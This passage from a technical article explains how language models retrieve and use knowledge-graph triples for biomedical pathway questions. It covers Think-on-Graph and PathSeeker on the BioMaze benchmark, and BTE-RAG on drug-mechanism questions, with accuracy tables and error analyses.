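| H, R, K, T | 5 | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| H, R, K, T, G | 6 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The best choice is H, R and K. Receptor R has no prize and requires two links, but the program could not keep both H and K without it because they are not directly connected. Gene G has a prize, but it is too small to offset the two links needed to include it. The prompt therefore contains the two triples that answer the question. A ranking of individual entities would have returned H, K and G, and left out the receptor that explains how H affects K.

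The cost per link, C, also limits how long a chain the method can keep. Suppose only the two ends of a chain have prizes, a and b, with a at least as large as b. Joining them with L links is worthwhile only if a + b − LC is greater than a, so L must be less than b/C. With b = 2 and C = 0.75, the longest chain has two links. At C = 0.5, the value He and colleagues used for one set of questions, the limit is three, and the full four-link route from H to G would only break even. Adding prizes for links or lowering C can allow longer chains, but lowering C also lets in more irrelevant entities. For pathways, C is best set according to the longest chain the questions require.

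Testing every possible subgraph would take far too long, so the program uses an algorithm whose running time grows almost in proportion to the size of the graph. For questions about Freebase, a general-knowledge graph, the program started with only the facts within two hops of the entities in the question. It reduced these graphs from an average of 100,627 tokens and 1,371 entities to 610 tokens and 18 entities.

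He and colleagues also report that the subgraph contained the answer to 70.49% of the questions, compared with 60.81% for a method that ranked triples one at a time. The first figure is identical to the share of questions their system answered correctly, so it may be a copying error, but the direction of the difference makes sense. The complete system also gives the model a learned numerical summary of the subgraph, which requires access to the model's internals, but the selection step works with any model. *Towards a Learnable Retriever for Textual Graph Question Answering* (2026) begins with the same selection step and then applies a trained retriever to the result.

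The method ignores the direction of links when it decides whether a subgraph is connected. If two drugs both inhibit receptor R, the method treats them as connected through R, although neither drug affects the other. A program should therefore check the direction of the links before presenting a subgraph as a causal chain.

### Browsing the graph step by step

A one-shot method has to judge relevance before it has seen any evidence, whereas a model that browses can use each result to choose the next step. It can't follow every route, because the number of routes grows too quickly. If every entity has 20 links, there are 20⁴, or 160,000, routes of four steps. *Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses beam search, which keeps only the best N partial routes after each step.

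1. The model picks out the entities in the question, and the search starts from up to N of them.
2. For each current entity, the program lists the types of relation that lead into or out of it. The model keeps the N most promising.
3. The program follows those relations and lists the entities at the other end. The model again keeps the best N.
4. The model judges whether the routes found so far are enough to answer the question. If so, it answers. If not, the search takes another step, up to a maximum depth D.

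For the question about hormone H and gene G, the search can start at both ends. The first round goes forwards from H to receptor R and backwards from G to factor T. The model classifies these two triples as insufficient, so the search continues. In the second round, both routes reach enzyme K, which completes the set of four triples. A search that started only at H and stopped after three steps would have ended at factor T, one link short of the gene.

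Each round needs up to N model calls to choose relations, N to choose entities and one to judge whether the evidence is sufficient. With the final answer, this makes at most

2ND + D + 1

calls. The two-ended search above, with N = 2 and D = 2, needs up to 11. Sun and colleagues' standard setting, with both values at 3, needs up to 22.

Some versions make fewer model calls. One lets the model choose relations but picks at random from the entities they lead to, which reduces the maximum to ND + D + 1, or 13 calls. Another ranks both by text similarity and needs only D + 1 calls, or four, but is substantially less accurate. Random choice is risky in a cell pathway, where "inhibits" may lead from one enzyme to a dozen unrelated proteins. *Paths-over-Graph* (2024) describes a system that lets users choose how much of the pruning the model does. In *TRACE the Evidence* (2024), the model builds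 a chain by choosing one triple at a time from a lettered list. It outputs only the letter, so each choice produces very little text.

Some systems plan a route before they search. *Evaluating Knowledge Graph Based Retrieval Augmented Generation Methods under Knowledge Incompleteness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares three methods, including RoG, which has a model propose sequences of relations and then retrieves the matching paths in the graph. This is efficient when the question implies the sequence, as "Who is the brother of …?" implies a parent and then that parent's child. It is harder to apply to the question about hormone H and gene G, because the question doesn't suggest an activation, two inhibitions and another activation.

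Ma and colleagues turn the question into an ordered list of triples with blanks. For example, "Which enzyme does the receptor for hormone H inhibit?" becomes (hormone H, activates, ?receptor) and (?receptor, inhibits, ?enzyme). The model also lists other ways the database might express each relation, such as "stimulates" for "activates". The program fills the first blank and uses the result to search for the second.

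An error in the first blank would spoil everything after it, so the program checks how clearly the best candidates stand out. It converts their relevance scores into probabilities pᵢ that add up to 1, and calculates the effective number of candidates:

N_eff = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

If four candidates are equally likely, N_eff is 4. If one has a probability of 0.85 and the other three have 0.05 each, N_eff is about 1.4. When N_eff is above a set threshold, the program retrieves text passages about that part of the question instead of passing the candidates to the next step. N_eff measures only how decisive the ranking is, so the program still passes on a wrong match if its probability is high. Ma and colleagues tested the method on general-knowledge questions, not scientific ones.

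Graph browsing also combines well with text. According to *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (2025), Think-on-Graph 2.0 retrieves passages about the entities it visits along with their triples. Zhao and colleagues developed PathSeeker, which browses a pathway graph, to answer the questions in BioMaze.

### Checking a drafted answer

Retrieval can also come after the model has attempted an answer. *Boosting Language Models Reasoning with Chain-of-Knowledge Prompting* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) puts a few worked examples in the prompt, and the model follows their format by writing the triples it is relying on, then an explanation, then its answer. A program then looks up each triple in a knowledge base. Triples it finds get full marks. A missing triple may still be true, so the program scores it by how well it fits the patterns in the rest of the knowledge base.

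The program also uses embeddings to measure whether the explanation matches the triples and the answer. The reliability score is a weighted average of the two checks:

score = γ × (mean score of the triples) + (1 − γ) × (match with the explanation)

The default value of γ is 0.5. If the score is below a threshold, the program adds correct triples from the knowledge base to the prompt in place of the doubtful ones, and the model tries again. After a maximum number of rounds, it gives the answer with the highest score.

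When the first draft passes, this method needs only one model call, so it takes little compute for questions that the model can mostly answer from memory. Its weakness for pathways is that averaging can hide a false triple. Suppose the model drafts the four triples between H and G but wrongly writes that enzyme K activates factor T. Three triples score 1 and the false one scores 0.1, for a mean of 0.775. If the explanation matches the draft with a score of 0.9, the total is 0.84, which would pass a threshold of 0.8 even though the one wrong sign reverses the conclusion about the gene. A pathway system should therefore require every triple to pass. It also needs a separate search for whatever the draft left out, because this method checks only the steps in the draft. Wang and colleagues tested the method mainly on common sense, general facts and arithmetic.

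### Turning triples into prompt text

A program can write the evidence as bare triples, as sentences or as a table. Sun and colleagues compared triples with sentences on samples of 1,000 general-knowledge questions. On one set, 76.2% of answers were correct with triples and 73.0% with sentences. On the other, the figures were 58.8% and 58.6%. Differences this small are weak evidence, but they give no reason to turn triples into polished prose.

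Rewriting can also introduce errors. In an example from Sun and colleagues, (Canberra, capital of, Australia) becomes "The capital of Canberra is Australia", which reverses the relation. The same error in a pathway would swap a protein with its inhibitor. Soman and colleagues avoid this by using a fixed rule that keeps the head, relation and tail in order.

He and colleagues write larger subgraphs as two lists. One contains the entities, each with a number, and the other contains the links, each written as a pair of entity numbers and a relation. This saves tokens when long names recur, but the reader has to look up the numbers to follow a chain. Full names are clearer for a pathway of ten or twenty links.

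The order of the evidence should match the question. For a single fact, the most relevant triple can come first. For a chain of facts, the triples should follow the path, so that the tail of each is the head of the next. Ma and colleagues order their evidence this way, listing each step of the question and then the source passages for that step. Where a pathway branches, each branch can have its own short list.

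Pruning must also account for the chain. Soman and colleagues keep a triple only if its similarity to the question is at least 0.5 and higher than that of three-quarters of the triples about the same disease, up to a limit of usually 150 triples. For a disease with 1,000 links, the similarity filter leaves at most 250 triples, and the limit reduces these to at most 150. This is reasonable for questions about a disease and its immediate neighbours, but it would probably delete the two middle triples of the pathway from H to G. A program should instead keep or discard all the triples in a path together.

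The best amount of evidence depends on the data. When He and colleagues raised k, the share of correct answers rose from 69.8% at k = 3 to 72.5% at k = 10, then fell to 70.4% at k = 20. Condensing the evidence also saves space. In *Paths-over-Graph*, summarising the paths reduced the input by up to 36% on one set of general-knowledge questions. But a summary may drop a sign or a cell type, so it is best to check it against the original triples.

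Each triple should keep its provenance, meaning the database or paper it came from, as in Soman and colleagues' system. A short label for each triple lets the model cite it in the answer, so readers can look up the source. This adds perhaps ten tokens per triple, which is worthwhile because it makes the answer checkable.

### Deciding what the model may add from memory

The prompt should specify whether the model may use facts that are not in the evidence. If the model may not, every statement in the answer can be traced to a source, but one missing triple can prevent an answer. If the model may also use its memory, it can fill such gaps, but the reader can't tell which steps have support.

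Sun and colleagues give an example of usefully combining the graph with the model's memory. The graph had no entry for Australia's majority party, but it included the prime minister, and the model supplied the prime minister's party from memory. Their system also answers entirely from memory if it reaches the maximum search depth without finding enough evidence. In science, it is usually best to let the model use its memory but require it to label anything it adds, so that readers know which steps to check first.

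Here is a complete prompt for the invented pathway. The names and sources are placeholders.

```
Question: In liver cells, does hormone H raise or lower the activity
of gene G?

Evidence, in order along the path (pathway database, release 12):
E1. Hormone H activates receptor R. Cell type: liver. Source: paper A.
E2. Receptor R inhibits enzyme K. Cell type: liver. Source: paper B.
E3. Enzyme K inhibits factor T. Cell type: not recorded. Source: paper B.
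E4. Factor T activates gene G. Cell type: liver. Source: paper C.

Instructions:
- Work through the path one link at a time. State whether each entity
  becomes more or less active, and cite the evidence label.
- If a step is missing, you may supply it from your own knowledge, but
  mark it "from memory".
- Treat a relation that is not listed as unknown, not as false.
- If the steps do not settle the question, say which fact is missing.
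- End with one line: raises, lowers or undetermined.
```

The prompt is about 250 tokens long. A good answer would say that the hormone raises the gene's activity and point out that E3 does not specify the cell type. The instruction to work link by link makes the model write out its intermediate steps, and the instruction about unlisted relations applies the open-world assumption.

### Matching the method to the question

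The table compares the number of model calls and tokens that the five retrieval methods use for one question. The call counts include the final answer but not entity linking, which may add one call. The token figures come from different systems and databases, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| Method | Model calls | Tokens | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 1 | 3,693 on average for SPOKE | Single facts, and details such as dose or cell type |
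| Generated query | 2, plus 1 for each repair | 8,006 on average with the whole SPOKE schema | Single facts, complete lists and counts |
| Connected subgraph | 1 | About 610 for a Freebase subgraph | Chains with both ends in the question |
| Beam search | Up to 22 at width and depth 3 | A short list of options in each call | Chains whose route or far end is unknown |
| Checking a draft | 1 per round | Worked examples, plus any corrections | Questions the model can mostly answer itself |

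Browsing is rarely worth the effort for single facts, because a query or a similarity search finds the fact in one step. The remaining effort is better put into entity linking. If the answer is a list, a query is the only one of these methods designed to return all of it.

For chains, the choice depends on whether the question gives both ends. "How does hormone H affect gene G?" does, so a path query or a connected subgraph can join them with very few model calls. "Which genes does hormone H eventually affect?" gives only the hormone, so the system has to explore. Smeros and colleagues point out that browsing systems often have to rediscover the database's structure for each new question, which can take dozens of steps. A practical compromise is to try a path query first and browse only if it returns nothing or far too much.

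The path alone is not enough to answer questions about interventions, because the effect of blocking enzyme K also depends on whatever else controls factor T. The system should therefore retrieve the other links that lead into each entity on the path. If each of the five entities has 20 such links, this adds 100 triples, or about 2,000 tokens at 20 tokens each. That is eight times the length of the prompt above, so it makes sense to keep only activation and inhibition links and to list them separately from the main path.

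## A worked case: cell-pathway questions and the KEGG database

In February 2025, Zhao and colleagues published BioMaze, a set of questions taken from research papers, and PathSeeker, a system for browsing a graph taken from KEGG. Because the questions and the graph came from different sources, the graph might lack the facts needed to answer a question. This makes BioMaze closer to what a biologist would experience than a benchmark generated from the graph itself, but it also makes wrong answers harder to explain.

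### From papers to questions

Zhao and colleagues started with more than 6,000 papers on cell pathways. Two language models, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, extracted experimental observations from the papers and turned each one into a yes/no question or an open-ended question. One yes/no question asks whether silencing the gene JunD in virus-infected T cells raises the activity of the gene for an enzyme called MMP-7. (It does not.) One open-ended question asks what the growth factor Flt3 ligand does to blood-forming cells from mice that lack the protein Stat5a. (It has no effect on them.)

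Automatic filters then removed questions that were vague, asked for a specific measurement or several facts, gave away the answer in their wording, or did not concern pathways. To check the labels, a model answered each question five times with the source paper's text in its prompt. A question stayed only if all five answers matched the label. Human experts reviewed the remaining questions and accepted about 40%, which left about 5,100, split almost evenly between the two formats.

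These checks make it likely that the source paper supports each answer. They don't test whether KEGG contains the steps that lead to it.

Zhao and colleagues classify every question in three ways, two of which matter most for the results. The first is whether the cause in the question is a normal part of the cell (a normal source) or an intervention (a perturbed source). In the invented pathway from earlier, "What does hormone H do to gene G?" has a normal source, and "What happens to gene G if a drug blocks receptor R?" has a perturbed one.

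The second classification is by whether something else has already altered the system. "What does hormone H do to gene G in cells that lack enzyme K?" has an intervened condition, while the two questions above have a natural one. The hormone has no effect on the gene in these cells because it acts only through enzyme K, so a model that relies only on the textbook pathway would answer incorrectly. The third classification is by target, which can be a single molecule, an interaction between molecules, or a function of the whole organism, such as brain development.

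### How PathSeeker browses the graph

Zhao and colleagues merged KEGG's pathway maps and networks into one graph of 8,939 entries and 15,131 links, which belong to 2,265 biological processes. An entry can be a gene, a small molecule or a group of related genes. The graph is sparse, with 1.7 links per entry, so one missing link can easily break a chain of connected entries. All the pathway maps in the published search example are human, yet BioMaze also has questions about bacteria, such as *Escherichia coli*, and about the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. If the rest of the graph is human too, it probably lacks many of the facts needed to answer those questions.

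PathSeeker searches this graph in a loop.

1. The model turns the question into keywords and runs a global search. The program returns the connected subgraph that best matches the keywords, using the prize-based selection of He and colleagues. The user sets a target size, and the program adjusts the cost per link until the subgraph is about that large.
2. The program removes any triples that the model has already seen.
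3. It puts the rest in depth-first order, which means following one branch to its end before starting the next. The steps of a chain then appear one after another.
4. It writes each triple on a numbered line. The numbering continues from one search to the next, so every triple keeps its own number.
5. The model reads the new lines and decides what to do next. It can run another global search, stop, or run a local search around any numbered line. A local search returns the best-matching connected subgraph from within a few hops of that line.
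6. When the browsing ends, a separate model call receives the question and all the triples found, but not the model's notes from the search, and writes the answer.

The local search lets the model retrieve detail from one part of the graph without specifying in advance which relations to follow. It returns a whole neighbourhood at once, whereas Think-on-Graph, the beam-search method, selects one link at a time.

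PathSeeker averaged about 1.5 global and 3.5 local searches per question. Around half the questions took four to six steps. About 10% of the yes/no questions and 6% of the open-ended ones took ten or more, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to missing pathway data. A long search may therefore indicate a gap in the database.

In Zhao and colleagues' published code, PathSeeker runs for at most 20 steps. Think-on-Graph is set to a width of 3 and a depth of 6, which allows up to 43 model calls per question by the earlier formula.

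### The adiponectin search

In one published search, the question was whether adiponectin, a hormone made by fat tissue, protects against fatty liver caused by long-term drinking. The question included the background that such drinking makes the liver produce more fat and burn less of it.

The model first ran a global search using nearly the whole question as keywords. This returned 20 triples, numbered 0 to 19, most of them from KEGG's map of alcoholic liver disease. In line 18, adiponectin activates its receptor, ADIPOR1, so the model ran a local search around that line and received 19 more triples. It then repeated the local search word for word, found nothing new and stopped.

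These are the lines that bear most directly on the question, in simplified form.

| Line | Triple | Search |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Ethanol indirectly inhibits ADIPOR1 | Global |
| 8 | Ethanol indirectly inhibits AMPK | Global |
| 18 | Adiponectin activates ADIPOR1 | Global |
| 33 | ADIPOR1 indirectly activates calcium signalling | Local |
| 34 | Calcium activates CAMKK2 | Local |
| 35 | CAMKK2 activates AMPK | Local |
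| 36 | ADIPOR1 indirectly activates PPAR-alpha | Local |
| 37 | PPAR-alpha raises the production of CPT1 | Local |

Depth-first order makes the two branches easy to follow. Lines 33 to 35 lead from the receptor ADIPOR1 to AMPK, an enzyme that regulates how cells use energy. Lines 36 and 37 then return to the receptor and lead to CPT1, which cells need in order to burn fat. Ethanol inhibits both ADIPOR1 and AMPK, and adiponectin activates both. The published example stops before the final answer, but these triples support a "yes".

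The global search also returned two genes involved in making fat, SREBF1 and SCD, but none of the 39 lines shows AMPK acting on them or on anything else. The triples therefore show how adiponectin could increase fat burning, but not how it could reduce fat production. To explain that, the model would have to rely on its training for what AMPK does. A local search around line 35 might have found the missing link, but the model repeated its previous search instead. The lines also refer to AMPK only as PRKAG2, a gene for one of its parts, so the model has to connect that name to AMPK too.

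### Accuracy with and without the graph

Zhao and colleagues compared PathSeeker with an unaided model and with three other methods that use the graph: Think-on-Graph, a text-only version of G-Retriever, and a Chain-of-Knowledge method that checks a drafted answer against triples. The unaided model either answered directly or reasoned step by step, with or without two worked examples in the prompt.

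The most detailed results are for two models, GPT-3.5 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The score for yes/no questions is the average of two accuracies, one on questions whose answer is "yes" and one on questions whose answer is "no", so guessing gives 50%. Llama 3.1 405B graded the open-ended answers. The table shows the percentage scores on questions with a perturbed source.

| Method | GPT-3.5, yes/no | Llama, yes/no | GPT-3.5, open | Llama, open |
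|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, two examples | 55.6 | 58.9 | – | – |
| Step by step, no examples | 61.5 | 54.4 | 61.5 | 57.2 |
| Step by step, two examples | 56.4 | 57.7 | 59.1 | 49.5 |
| Think-on-Graph | 50.8 | 55.3 | 59.9 | 49.5 |
| Chain-of-Knowledge | 54.1 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 55.2 |
| G-Retriever | 59.3 | 57.7 | 61.5 | 51.2 |
| PathSeeker | **63.9** | **60.3** | **64.3** | **60.8** |

PathSeeker has the best score in every column, but the size of its lead depends on the baseline. On yes/no questions with GPT-3.5, it beat step-by-step prompting with two examples by 7.5 points, but beat the same prompting without examples by only 2.5. Worked examples often lowered the unaided models' scores. On open-ended questions about whole-organism functions, GPT-3.5's score fell from 66.7% to 53.3% when examples were added.

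A stricter test compares PathSeeker with the best unaided score for each question type, whichever prompt produced it. The next table gives the differences in percentage points.

| Type of question | GPT-3.5, yes/no | Llama, yes/no | GPT-3.5, open | Llama, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal source | −1.4 | +0.7 | +1.6 | −1.1 |
| Perturbed source | +2.5 | +1.4 | +2.8 | +3.6 |
| Natural condition | −5.3 | +1.9 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
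| Intervened condition | +3.4 | +3.7 | +1.3 | +9.4 |

PathSeeker's gains are almost entirely on questions about altered systems. It was ahead in all eight comparisons with a perturbed source or an intervened condition, but in only three of the other eight. This makes sense because a model can often recall a pathway's normal behaviour from textbooks, while a question about an intervention requires it to work through each link.

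Most of the individual gains are too small to be conclusive. Judging from the published averages, about half of the open-ended questions have a perturbed source and about an eighth have an intervened condition. If each run covered all the questions, the margin of error is almost 3 points either way for a perturbed-source score and more than 5 for an intervened-condition score. The consistent direction of the eight comparisons is therefore better evidence than any one figure, but the comparisons are not independent because the two classifications overlap.

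The loss of 5.3 points on natural conditions is also odd. With GPT-3.5, PathSeeker scored 57.5% on these questions, but at least 62.7% on every other type of yes/no question, including those with a normal source. The way the score averages the two answers or an error in the table could explain some of this difference.

The other graph methods did not reliably help. With GPT-3.5, Think-on-Graph did little better than guessing on yes/no questions with a perturbed source, but scored 62.5% on those with an intervened condition, almost the same as PathSeeker. Poorly chosen triples can evidently make a small model less accurate than it would be with none. On open-ended questions with a normal source, Llama scored 62.8% when reasoning step by step unaided, but only 52.1% with Think-on-Graph and 53.8% with G-Retriever.

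Of the methods tested with GPT-3.5, Chain-of-Knowledge scored highest on open-ended questions with a normal source (70.3%) and lowest on those with a perturbed source (54.0%). This fits a method that drafts its first answer from memory, since that draft is most likely to be wrong when the biological system is behaving abnormally. The benefit was also modest in a later test with a larger model. In *AdaPath* (2026), which covers a different set of biomedical questions, Llama 3.1 70B scored 37.9 with step-by-step reasoning and 41.0 with Chain-of-Knowledge.

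Zhao and colleagues also grouped the questions by how many reasoning steps each requires, which they estimated by having Llama 3.1 405B explain each correct answer. The unaided model's accuracy fell as the number of steps rose, while PathSeeker's was more stable. Larger models, up to GPT-4, did better overall, but they too were less accurate on perturbed and intervened questions than on normal and natural ones.

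PathSeeker's results may not come from the graph alone. The published commands include an option to merge in a step-by-step answer, set to "uncertain", which suggests that the program uses the model's own reasoning when the graph doesn't give a clear answer. This fallback is sensible, but if Zhao and colleagues used it for the published scores, some of PathSeeker's correct answers came from the model's memory.

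### Removing one component at a time

Zhao and colleagues removed parts of PathSeeker one at a time and reran the small Llama model to see which parts matter. The table shows the resulting accuracy in percent.

| Version | Yes/no | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Complete PathSeeker | 61.9 | 61.2 |
| Without removal of repeated triples | 57.5 | 59.0 |
| Without depth-first order | 58.6 | 55.8 |
| Without the conversion of triples to text | 58.3 | 57.1 |
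| Without local search | 57.8 | 57.5 |
| Without the separate final call | 57.0 | 58.3 |

The separate final call mattered most for the yes/no questions. For the open-ended ones, depth-first order mattered most, and removing it lowered the score by 5.4 points. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless describe the final call as the most important component, because a long record of searches otherwise makes the answers worse.

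The gain from the graph is fragile. On open-ended questions, the unaided Llama model reasoning step by step answered about 60% correctly, judging from its scores on normal and perturbed sources. The complete PathSeeker scored only about one percentage point higher, and removing any component put it below the unaided model. Retrieving suitable triples is therefore not enough if the prompt presents them badly.

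### Four types of error

Zhao and colleagues then examined why answers failed. With a doctoral student in biology, they took a random sample of 200 wrong answers from step-by-step prompting and PathSeeker and sorted them by hand into four types.

| Type | What goes wrong | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Unresolved conclusion | The model gives no definite answer | It called for more research on whether the fusion protein E2A-Pbx1 affects the gene WNT-16. The protein activates it. |
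| Incomplete answer | The answer lacks an essential detail | It explained how immune cells keep clearing dead cells by "metabolic reprogramming", but did not mention that they convert arginine and ornithine into putrescine. |
| Omission | The reasoning leaves out a step or branch that decides the outcome | It said that the protein BAMBI slows cell division driven by the Wnt pathway. It had overlooked BAMBI's links to that pathway, which speed division up. |
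| Faulty reasoning | The model has the right pathway but draws the wrong conclusion | It predicted that *Salmonella* without the protein GogB would do less damage to the gut. They do more, because GogB restrains inflammation. |

The unaided model's most common error was faulty reasoning, and omissions were another major error. With PathSeeker, faulty reasoning became much less common, omissions became the main error, and the model failed to reach a conclusion less often. Zhao and colleagues write that the omissions were often due to database limitations and browsing problems.

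The graph may also have increased the number of omissions, not just their share. With Llama on open-ended questions, about 40% of answers were wrong without the graph and 39% with it, so if one type of error became much rarer, others must have become more common. The increase in omissions is an inference, because Zhao and colleagues do not say how the sample was divided between models. One plausible explanation is that the model follows the retrieved triples closely and treats them as the whole pathway.

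The types are also harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest. One example of faulty reasoning by the unaided model concerns EspF, a protein that some harmful strains of *E. coli* inject into gut cells. EspF binds to a protein called Abcf2 and triggers the cutting of enzymes called caspases, which leads to cell death. The question is what happens to this cutting if the cell makes less Abcf2. The model predicted less cutting, on the assumption that Abcf2 helps EspF. In fact, Abcf2 inhibits one of the caspases, so the cutting increases.

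Zhao and colleagues count this as a mistake in reasoning, although the model's logic was sound and it lacked only the correct sign for one link. A graph supplies that sign, so some of the fall in "faulty reasoning" probably reflects better information rather than better deduction.

### The heparin question

The example of an omission by PathSeeker is about heparin, best known as a blood thinner, which the body stores in immune cells called mast cells. The question is how a lack of mast cell heparin in mice affects the formation and breakdown of angiotensin II, a hormone that raises blood pressure, in cultures of their abdominal cells. In the experiment, both decreased strongly.

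PathSeeker's evidence included carboxypeptidase A3, an enzyme that breaks down the hormone angiotensin II, and ACE, an enzyme that forms it. The model reasoned that a lack of heparin might impair the breakdown, causing the hormone to build up. It was right about the breakdown but missed half of the answer, because it concluded that heparin mainly affects this step and not the hormone's formation.

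The model's answer included the step that converts angiotensin I into angiotensin II, although Zhao and colleagues classify this as an omission on the grounds that the step was neglected. The answer named ACE and noted that the triple did not show any effect of heparin. It did not include the fact that heparin helps activate other enzymes in mast cells, which also form angiotensin II.

None of the retrieved pathways includes heparin. Llama 3.1 405B generated the reference explanation for this question, as it did for the other examples. The explanation acknowledges that heparin is missing from the evidence, and its link between heparin and the mast cell enzymes comes from the model's training. But it covers only why less of the hormone forms, not why less of it breaks down.

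The answer alone does not show whether KEGG lacks this link or the search missed it. Looking for heparin and the enzymes in the graph by hand could settle this, but Zhao and colleagues do not report such a check. They also do not report how many omissions had each cause or how many of the questions the graph covers.

### Grading, newer models and later tests

A language model graded the open-ended answers and agreed with human graders 96% of the time. They disagreed on answers that were close to correct but lacked detail. Many incomplete answers also lack detail, so the grader is least reliable for one of the error types under study. The same model helped write the questions, which could favour answers phrased in a similar way.

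The grading also covers only the final answer, so a model that answers "yes" for the wrong reason gets full marks. This is especially likely because half of the questions have only two possible answers. *BIOME-Bench* (2025), a later benchmark, criticizes BioMaze for emphasizing navigation through the graph over complete explanations of how a change in one molecule leads to an outcome.

GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B are also far weaker than current models, which probably know many more pathways without retrieval. *Benchmarking biochemical networks generated by large language models* (Tewari, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) shows that general-purpose models can generate up to 91% of the reactions in a bacterial metabolic network. A current model might therefore gain less from a graph of well-known pathways, but it might also make better use of the triples. We therefore can't tell from the 2025 results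 how much PathSeeker would help today.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DeepER-Med*, later used BioMaze to test a medical research system from the US National Institutes of Health. The system, which uses GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro, divides a question into smaller ones, then searches PubMed, a large index of biomedical papers. If a smaller question is about how things are related, the system first uses the merged graph PrimeKG to find more search terms. It answered 90.6% of BioMaze's 2,523 open-ended questions correctly. On the 2,622 yes/no questions, its accuracy was 7% higher than GPT-4o's when GPT-4o reasoned step by step.

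PathSeeker's overall score on the open-ended questions was between 61% and 66%, but most of the difference from DeepER-Med's score probably has little to do with the graph. Gemini 3 Pro, which writes DeepER-Med's answers, is a much stronger model than either model in the PathSeeker tables. Wang and colleagues also used a different grader, GPT-5.2, which agreed with human graders 90% of the time.

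The two systems also faced different tasks. BioMaze's questions come from published papers, so a PubMed search can find the paper that reports the answer. The model then only has to read the result, whereas PathSeeker had to work it out from the links in a pathway. Searching PubMed would be better for learning what past experiments found, but no paper reports the result of an experiment that nobody has done, so the system then has to reason from the pathway.

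The graph appeared to help DeepER-Med search. When Wang and colleagues removed the graph, performance fell by about 11.3% on one set of questions and 5.2% on another. In a separate review of answers to 100 questions from medical researchers, experts found that the system sometimes listed several relevant studies without explaining how the biology in them fits together. So even a strong model with access to the literature can leave out the links between the facts it finds.

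## How much accuracy retrieval adds

On questions about altered cells, PathSeeker beat the best unaided score by 1 to 9 percentage points. In other biomedical tests, the effect of retrieval on accuracy ranged from a gain of 44 points to a loss of 27. Much of this range comes from differences in how strong the model is, whether the model or a program does the searching, and where the questions come from.

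### BTE-RAG and the mechanisms of drugs

Joy and Su (2026), in *Federated knowledge retrieval elevates large language model performance on biomedical benchmarks*, report some of the largest gains. Their system, BTE-RAG, retrieves triples from BioThings Explorer (BTE), a service that queries 61 biomedical sources and joins the results into one graph. The questions come from DrugMechDB, a database of 5,666 curated paths that explain, step by step, how a drug treats a disease. For each question, the model must name an entity that has been removed from one of these paths.

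| Question set | Questions | Given | To be named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes | 798 | Drug and disease | The gene most important to the drug's effect |
| Metabolites | 201 | Drug and disease | The biochemical substance the drug affects |
| Drugs | 842 | Disease and biological process | A drug that treats the disease through that process |

For a gene question, the retrieval program requests every gene linked directly to the drug or to the disease, turns the triples into sentences and adds them to the prompt. Joy and Su supplied the database code for each drug and disease, so the program doesn't have to recognise names. In a separate test, GPT-3.5 picked out all the necessary entities in 89–99% of the questions, so a system that also had to recognise the names would probably score slightly lower.

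They also used GeneTuring, a public set of questions about which gene is related to a disease, and ran a rival system, GeneGPT. GeneGPT prompts a model with instructions and worked examples, and the model then writes its own calls to the web services of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information. The table shows the percentage of gene answers that exactly matched the answer key.

| Questions | Model | Unaided | BTE-RAG | GeneGPT, full prompt | GeneGPT, short prompt |
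|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug mechanisms | GPT-4o mini | 51.0 | **75.8** | 37.2 | 45.2 |
| Drug mechanisms | GPT-4o | 69.8 | **78.6** | 42.7 | 44.0 |
| GeneTuring | GPT-4o mini | 33 | **77** | 29 | 32 |
| GeneTuring | GPT-4o | 56 | **80** | 59 | 64 |

With BTE-RAG, the small model outscored the unaided large one on both sets. Its input tokens cost about one-seventeenth as much at the time, but the saving disappears if the evidence makes the prompt more than 17 times longer, which can easily happen with a one-sentence question.

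GeneGPT lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on drug mechanisms by 26 to 27 points, probably because records about genes contain little about how a particular drug works.

Metabolite and drug names are less standardized than gene names, so Joy and Su scored metabolite and drug answers by comparing embeddings. In the next table, a close match is an answer whose cosine similarity to the answer key was at least 0.90.

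| Questions | Model | Close matches, unaided | Close matches, BTE-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metabolites | GPT-4o mini | 28 (13.9%) | 51 (25.4%) |
| Metabolites | GPT-4o | 30 (14.9%) | 53 (26.4%) |
| Drugs | GPT-4o mini | 13.1% | 13.7% |
| Drugs | GPT-4o | 129 (15.3%) | 144 (17.1%) |

The metabolite gains are about 11.5 points each. The paper's abstract gives them as relative increases of 82% and 77%, which are large because the starting scores were low. On the drug questions, a comparison of each answer with and without retrieval found no significant difference.

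The low drug scores may be due as much to the answer key as to the models. Several drugs often treat one disease through the same process, but the key lists only one of them as correct. A model that names a different, equally effective drug gets no credit, and retrieving a longer list of suitable drugs doesn't show which one the curators chose.

### Corrected and spoiled answers

Retrieval can make some answers worse even when it raises overall accuracy. On the gene questions, BTE-RAG corrected 245 of GPT-4o mini's wrong answers but made 47 of its right answers wrong. The other figures in this table can be calculated from the two accuracies.

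| | Right with BTE-RAG | Wrong with BTE-RAG | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right unaided | 360 | 47 | 407 |
| Wrong unaided | 245 | 146 | 391 |
| Total | 605 | 193 | 798 |

Retrieval corrected 245 of 798 answers and made 47 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 198 answers, or 24.8 percentage points. For GPT-4o, it corrected 119 and made 49 wrong, a net gain of 70 answers, or 8.8 points.

McNemar's test estimates whether chance could produce such a difference. It ignores the 506 answers that stayed right or stayed wrong, since they don't favour either method. If retrieval made no real difference, each of the 292 changed answers would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, so there would be about 146 of each kind. With b corrected answers and c spoiled ones, the test statistic is

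χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

The test statistic is 198²/292, or 134, for GPT-4o mini and 70²/168, or 29, for GPT-4o. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so both gains are clearly real for these questions. The same counts give margins of error of about ±4 percentage points for GPT-4o mini and ±3 for GPT-4o. The test can't detect bias in the questions.

The counts also help explain why strong models gain less. Let a be the unaided accuracy, r the share of wrong answers that retrieval corrects, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

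gain = r(1 − a) − sa

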